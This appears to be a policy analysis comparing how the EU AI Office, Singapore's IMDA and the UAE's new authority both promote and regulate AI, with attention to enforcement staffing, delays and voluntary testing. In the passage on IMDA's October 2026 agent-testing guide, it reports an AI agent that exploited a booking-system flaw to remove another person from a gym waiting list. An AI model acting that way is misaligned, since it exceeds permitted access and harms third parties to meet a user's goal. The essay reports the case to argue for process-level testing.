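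On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

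The threat would be more credible if the office had more people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models when the powers took effect. The New York Times put the number at about 40 in September, fewer than half the number of technical specialists at Britain's institute. The omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but it guarantees no particular sum because the funding is subject to the normal budget process.

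Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Uuk summarises Voss's criticism alongside the New York Times's findings that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation and that a lack of staff and money had hindered enforcement. The Hugging Face case also revealed a gap in the Act, which generally exempts testing before a model's release. An enforcer with no interest in promoting AI would have faced the same legal doubt.

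### National authorities

Each member state must appoint at least one market surveillance authority to enforce the rules for most other AI systems. Article 70 of the AI Act requires these authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias". Member states must give them enough money and expert staff, and report to the Commission every two years on whether these resources are adequate. The Act sets no such standard of independence for the AI Office. The EU treaties require the Commission to be independent of governments and other outside bodies, but this does not protect enforcement from the Commission's own industrial policy.

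National authorities can also both promote AI and enforce the AI Act, since Article 70 governs how they use their powers but does not forbid them to promote AI. Italy's 2025 AI law, for example, makes its cybersecurity agency responsible for inspecting AI systems and for promoting AI in cybersecurity. Every country must also have at least one regulatory sandbox for testing AI, and its authority may advise firms. The Act is stricter about AI used in policing, border control and the courts, where the supervisor must be a data protection authority or have comparable independence.

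Many member states were also late in naming their authorities. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would act as the single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing that Gao cites.

The omnibus has since moved more of the work to Brussels. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can enter and seal business premises and impose daily penalties. This makes sense for a chatbot that people use in every member state, but it also moves systems from authorities that must act independently to an office with promotional duties. National authorities can ask the office to investigate. It must tell them within four months whether it will, and give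 reasons if it refuses. British ministers imposed no comparable duty on regulators when they asked them to support growth.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package to simplify the EU's digital rules. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The final text became law on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were due to start. Parliament and the Council accepted most of the delay the Commission wanted but restored some of the safeguards it had proposed to drop.

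| | Original Act | Commission's proposal | Law since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | After the Commission confirms that firms have the support they need, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in products such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | The same, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
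| Registering systems on a high-risk list that the provider considers not high-risk | Required | Not required | Required, with less detail |
| Staff's understanding of AI | Firms must ensure a sufficient level | Governments should encourage firms | Firms must take steps to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

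Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a proposal under which the start of the high-risk rules would have depended on a decision by the Commission. This would have given the body that promotes AI a say in when the main safety rules for AI began. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, the latest the Commission had suggested, so the rules cannot start early even if everything is ready.

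A system on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses can be exempt from the requirements if, for example, it only does preparatory work for a human decision. Registration matters because providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers that claim an exemption to register. *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) lists the return of this duty among the main changes in the May agreement.

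But the register will contain less information than the original Act required. Statewatch's *Annex II* reproduces the earlier list of required entries. The omnibus deleted two of them, a short summary of why the provider thought the system was not high-risk and the list of countries where it was available. Suppose one company sells software that checks whether job applications are complete, and another sells software that also suggests which applicants to read first. Both could register their systems as "preparatory", and without the summary an outsider would find them harder to tell apart. National authorities can still demand the provider's full assessment, but they need a reason to ask. American agencies, by contrast, must publish a summary of the decision when they reclassify a high-impact tool.

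The delay also postpones one of the Act's most direct protections against overtrust. Developers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing those systems to remain aware of automation bias. This duty was due to apply to recruitment and benefits systems from August 2026, but will now start 16 months later.

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's text, selling a single unit before then is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

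### Were the standards the real reason?

The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust, for example, but does not specify how to measure this. Standards fill in such details, and the law presumes that a firm that follows them has complied. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they were late. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) said that the new dates would ensure that standards and other support were in place before the rules applied. Another reason given in the omnibus is the late appointment of national authorities.

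This argument has some merit. With few inspectors at work in August 2026, developers could have attached CE marks to their products with little fear of inspection. As the example of the 100 systems shows, buyers would have learned nothing from such marks, which could have led people to trust the bad systems too.

Critics thought the EU could have kept more of the timetable. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. They also warned that ending registration would encourage providers to claim undeserved exemptions. More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions had already called the wider package the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. The Act also does not make compliance depend on standards. A firm can test its system and keep records without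 them, and the Commission can write common specifications itself if the standards are late. The delay helped governments and firms that had not prepared, but it postponed protection for the people the rules were meant to protect.

The late standards only partly explain why the Commission changed its mind. In July 2025, dozens of large European companies asked for a two-year pause, and Regnier ruled one out even though the April deadline for the standards had already passed. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay, which it presented as part of an effort to "boost Europe's competitiveness". Pressure from industry and the Trump administration had been growing, and the delays to the standards may also have come to look worse. Mark and Morison, whose article appeared the same day as the Commission's package, had already found that the EU, the United States and China were all starting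 to favour innovation over precaution.

Despite competitive pressure, the omnibus added a ban on sexual deepfakes, gave the AI Office stronger powers, and left the requirements largely intact for the high-risk systems that will have to meet them. Parliament and the Council gave way mainly on timing and paperwork. The Commission's explanation will be easier to test in December 2027. If the standards are ready by then and the Commission still asks for more time, competitiveness will be the more likely reason.

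## Singapore: one agency that develops and regulates the digital sector

Singapore deliberately combined the jobs of promotion and regulation, which Congress separated when it split the AEC. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is legally required both to build up the digital industry and to regulate parts of it. For AI, IMDA relies mostly on voluntary guidance and testing. It has no general power to order an unsafe AI product off the market, a power the European Commission now has over general-purpose models.

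### Why Singapore merged the two jobs

The government created IMDA in 2016 by merging its telecommunications and media authorities. The old media authority, MDA, said at the time that one body should develop and regulate both sectors because their technologies were converging. The digital development ministry's (MDDI) *Public Consultation on the Draft Info-Communications Media Development Authority (Amendment) Bill* (2025) still calls IMDA "the single regulator and developer" for both sectors.

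The first function listed in IMDA's statute is to promote the industry's efficiency, competitiveness and development, according to Legal Wires' *Info-communications Media Development Authority Act 2016*. IMDA must also regulate telecommunications and media services, encourage the use of information technology and, "where suitable", promote self-regulation. The minister can give IMDA directions. Like the FAA's 1958 mandate, the list of functions does not rank protection above growth.

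The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is also the Personal Data Protection Commission, under a provision quoted in LawPlayer's *Personal Data Protection Commission*. In that role it can fine companies but not ministries, because Singapore's data protection law exempts public agencies, which follow separate government rules.

Singapore has no general AI law. In a reply to parliament in July, MDDI (2026) argued that existing laws already deal with many of the risks, and that the government would add rules where those laws proved inadequate. The result is a patchwork:

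| Risk | Who deals with it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of personal data by companies | IMDA, as data protection regulator | Yes |
| Harmful content on social media | IMDA, and a new Online Safety Commission | Yes |
| Scams that use AI | Police | Yes |
| Faked images or speech of election candidates | Election authorities | Yes |
| Unfair hiring | Employment authorities | Yes, once a new law takes effect |
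| AI in medical devices | Health Sciences Authority | Yes |
| Other AI in hospitals and clinics | Health ministry | Mostly guidelines |
| Banks' use of AI | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Guidelines, backed by general powers over banks |
| AI agents that act for a user | IMDA | No |

### Guides and tests

IMDA published its first Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 and has since added versions for generative AI and for AI agents. The agent framework dates from 22 January 2026 (Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*) and is not legally binding. As MDDI (2026) summarised it in May, firms should not let an agent take high-stakes or irreversible actions without human review, and should tell people when they are dealing with an agent.

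AI Verify, IMDA's testing toolkit, combines technical tests, such as checking whether a system treats groups of people differently, with questions about how the firm manages the system. IMDA launched it in 2022 after consulting companies that included Google, Microsoft and the Singaporean bank DBS, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. The agency made the software free to copy in 2023 and extended the framework to generative AI in 2025.

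A firm can run the AI Verify toolkit's tests itself. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) stated that the toolkit set no ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". If a recruitment tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, for example, the toolkit can measure the gap, but the firm decides whether the gap is acceptable and whether to disclose it.

The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, now runs the programme. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot it organised in 2025, in which 16 specialist firms tested AI applications from 17 organisations. A permanent scheme for matching companies with testers followed.

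In October 2026 IMDA published a guide to testing agents, and the foundation accredited its first five testing firms. The guide recommends examining everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that exploited a flaw in a gym's booking system to remove another person from a waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent's user had moved up the list might have counted this as a success.

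### The case for one agency

With about six million people, Singapore has few engineers who can evaluate an AI system, and two agencies would have to compete for them. IMDA helps firms test their products, and the people who write the guidance can learn from those firms. The agent guide, for example, drew on the matching scheme, the national AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies.

Regulators can also change guidance quickly. IMDA updated the agent framework within months of issuing it, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That speed is useful when nobody knows what the right rule is. Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said in July that the risks of agents "are honestly not completely well understood", as quoted in Singapore Law Watch's *Privacy and Data Protection Law*. MDDI also values guidelines because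 regulators get feedback from them before writing binding rules. The EU instead passed a law first and then postponed much of it. But a regulator with the power to make binding rules can revise those quickly too, so speed is a reason to keep technical detail out of statutes, but only a weak reason to avoid binding rules altogether.

Firms find testing more attractive as a service than as an inspection. Small companies may have nobody who knows how to test a chatbot, and Teo presented the agent framework partly as a way to share know-how with them (The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026)). Firms may also be more open with a body that is trying to help them, as airlines were with the FAA in their joint safety programme. But a firm whose chatbot leaked customers' data during a test would be revealing the leak to a subsidiary of IMDA, which can fine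 the firm.

Singapore is also too small a market to set terms for foreign developers. A strict rule might only persuade a company not to sell there, whereas a respected testing method could spread to other countries. The government plans to promote common testing tools for AI agents when it chairs ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, in 2027 (AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026)).

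The Monetary Authority of Singapore may be the best argument for giving one agency both roles. It supervises banks and also has a legal duty to develop Singapore as a financial centre, yet in 2016 it closed the local operations of two Swiss banks over money linked to the Malaysian state fund 1MDB. In 2025 it fined nine financial institutions a total of S$27.45 million for weak controls against money laundering. A financial centre needs a clean reputation, so punishing a bank can also promote the industry. IMDA could reason the same way about AI. But the Monetary Authority licenses the firms it supervises and can close them, while IMDA has no comparable power over AI developers.

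### What a voluntary system misses

Opposition and government members of parliament have asked several times when the guidance will become binding. Sylvia Lim, of the opposition Workers' Party, asked in May what would turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI promised to monitor how firms used agents and adjust the framework, but did not say what would prompt that change. In February, after Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot Grok, Cai Yinzhou asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with its general framework. MDDI (2026) answered that testing standards were still developing and pointed to its guidelines, AI Verify and online safety rules, but did not describe an audit.

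The firms that volunteer for testing are probably the careful ones. Suppose companies sell 1,000 AI products, of which 100 have a serious fault, and they volunteer half of the sound products for testing but only a fifth of the faulty ones. If the test finds 90% of faults and firms fix whatever it finds, voluntary testing removes 18 of the 100 faults, while compulsory testing would remove 90.

With voluntary testing, buyers could still avoid most of the danger if they knew which products had been tested. In this example, only 2 of the 470 tested products would be faulty (0.4%), compared with 80 of the 530 untested ones (15%). But firms do not have to disclose whether they tested, and someone refused a loan or a job because of an untested tool did not choose that tool.

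Testing may also come late. According to the AI Verify Foundation, almost all the applications in the 2025 pilot were already in use, though mostly with people checking their output. Testing them at that stage did give the testers realistic conditions.

Singapore's civil service may underestimate the weakness of relying on human review. ETHOS's *AI in Government* (2025), an article from the college that trains the country's officials, draws lessons from the Dutch benefits scandal but wrongly claims that no human officials assessed the algorithm's results. An official who reads this might conclude that adding a reviewer would have prevented the harm, but the Dutch office already had reviewers.

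Teo has compared AI with aviation, which is regulated much more strictly. Lee (2026), in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*, reports a post in which Teo said that passengers board planes because thousands of standards and regulations protect them, and that AI would need "similar set-ups" in time. Singapore would build its safeguards alongside adoption, but aviation safety is compulsory and a new type of aircraft must be tested before an airline can fly it. In October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), so it may be moving closer to aviation's approach.

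### Would a promoter publish bad news?

IMDA's testing is meant to increase the use of AI. Ng said the October measures aimed to help organisations "adopt AI with greater confidence". The government also subsidises adoption by letting companies deduct 400% of up to S$50,000 of annual AI spending from their taxable income in 2027 and 2028. At the 17% corporate tax rate, a profitable company that spends the full S$50,000 would save S$34,000 in tax, compared with S$8,500 under an ordinary deduction. The government could ask firms to publish a test result in return for the deduction, which would not require an AI law.

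Singapore also hopes to sell testing to the rest of the world. *Singapore refreshes AI strategy to support industrial-scale deployment* (Galvez, 2026) reports that the country's strategy update in May presented it as a global hub for testing industrial AI and agents. Selling tests could encourage rigour, because customers are unlikely to pay for tests that never find anything. It could also make the AI Verify Foundation reluctant to criticise testers it wants to see succeed. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* charges no fee and offers accredited firms introductions to customers. Besides technical skill, applicants must show a commitment to business activity in Singapore, which is not evidence of how well they test. The foundation states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe.

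IMDA has published some unflattering results. In early 2025 it reported on an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries got biased answers from well-known language models. But findings about stereotypes do the industry less harm than evidence that a named company's product gives dangerous advice, and such evidence is scarce. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025), a case study from the pilot, describes testing a road safety chatbot for invented answers but identifies the company behind it only as a multinational insurer. Anonymity probably persuaded more firms to take part, but it also means that drivers who use the chatbot cannot look up its test results.

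The Singapore AI Safety Institute has likewise taken part in an international test whose published findings cover the testing method, not how the models performed (Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). That was sensible for a first exercise, which found that small differences in method could change the results a great deal, but the public cannot learn from the findings which models are safer.

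### Evidence that could settle the matter

The clearest evidence on the effect of IMDA's combined role would be a yearly count of the products tested under the foundation's schemes, the number with serious faults, and the number that firms then fixed or withdrew. Outside researchers could also retest a random sample of these products without knowing the earlier results. If they found few new faults, the combined role would look harmless, and perhaps helpful. If they found many, further work would be needed to determine whether the original testers had lacked skill or had reasons to be lenient. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison or an independent audit of AI Verify.

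IMDA's enforcement of data protection law is only indirect evidence of how it would regulate AI. In 2019 it imposed fines totalling S$1 million on a public hospital group and its IT supplier, after hackers stole the records of 1.5 million patients. In 2025 it fined the Marina Bay Sands resort S$315,000 over another breach. So an agency that promotes the digital sector can punish prominent organisations, including state-owned ones, when it has a binding law to enforce. It is unknown whether IMDA would be as firm about AI, because its AI frameworks contain no binding rules.

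In the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual survey by a public relations firm, about three-quarters of respondents in Singapore trusted their government, among the highest shares in the 28 countries covered. That trust may well be warranted. Transparency International's 2024 Corruption Perceptions Index ranked Singapore third least corrupt, and people deal with its housing, health and tax agencies often enough to know whether they work. Someone who has had good service from them for 30 years has reasonable grounds to expect it to continue.

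But a survey alone cannot show that the trust is calibrated. People can trust the tax office and still know little about an AI tool that another agency introduced last month. Singaporeans may also hear less about failures than people in countries with a freer press, since Reporters Without Borders ranks Singapore in the bottom half of countries for press freedom. ETHOS notes that the flaws in the Dutch system came to light only through investigative journalism and parliamentary inquiries. A better survey would ask the same people about several government tools with known error rates and check whether they trusted the more accurate ones more.

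### TraceTogether

Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing programme shows that high trust can rest on a false assurance. The government launched the TraceTogether app in March 2020 and later gave out tokens as an alternative. Both exchanged signals with nearby devices so health officials could find people who had been close to someone infected. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the country's digital programme, promised in June 2020 that the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period."

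On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a junior home affairs minister, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Their general powers to demand evidence had always covered it, and they had already used the data in a murder case. The government changed the app's privacy statement the same day, and Balakrishnan said that he had not thought of those powers when he made his promise. By the time Tan spoke, more than three-quarters of residents were taking part. A survey in December 2020 would presumably have found that most of them trusted the scheme, but through no fault of their own they would have been wrong about police access.

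After a public outcry, parliament passed a law within a month. It limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism, and made misuse punishable by up to two years in prison. Critics wanted no exceptions, since the original promise had contained none. But the law gave people a firmer guarantee than a minister's word, and it exposed officials to punishment if they broke it, which is close to what O'Neill means by an institution making itself vulnerable.

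It is hard to say how much trust the government lost. Participation passed 90% later that year, but from May people needed the app or token to enter shopping malls and many other places, so the figure does not measure trust. IMDA did not cause the error, which lay in how a minister encouraged people to join, and as data protection regulator it had no power over a government programme. A separate AI regulator would have prevented the error only if it had authority over public agencies.

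### The United Arab Emirates

In June 2026 the United Arab Emirates went further than Singapore and created a single Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which reports to the cabinet and is chaired by Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister for AI. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, it will lead the national AI strategy, work to increase the digital economy's share of GDP, set standards for AI and data, and ensure that federal bodies comply with them. It will also run AI-powered data platforms for the government, so it may have to judge systems that it operates itself, whereas in Singapore a separate agency, GovTech, builds much of the government's technology. In *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis welcomes the merger because it could end years of confusion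 over who enforces the country's 2021 data protection law, which still lacks the detailed regulations needed to apply it. The firm also wonders whether work on AI and digital government will crowd out data protection. Whether the authority issues those regulations in its first year will be an early sign of whether it puts regulation or promotion first.
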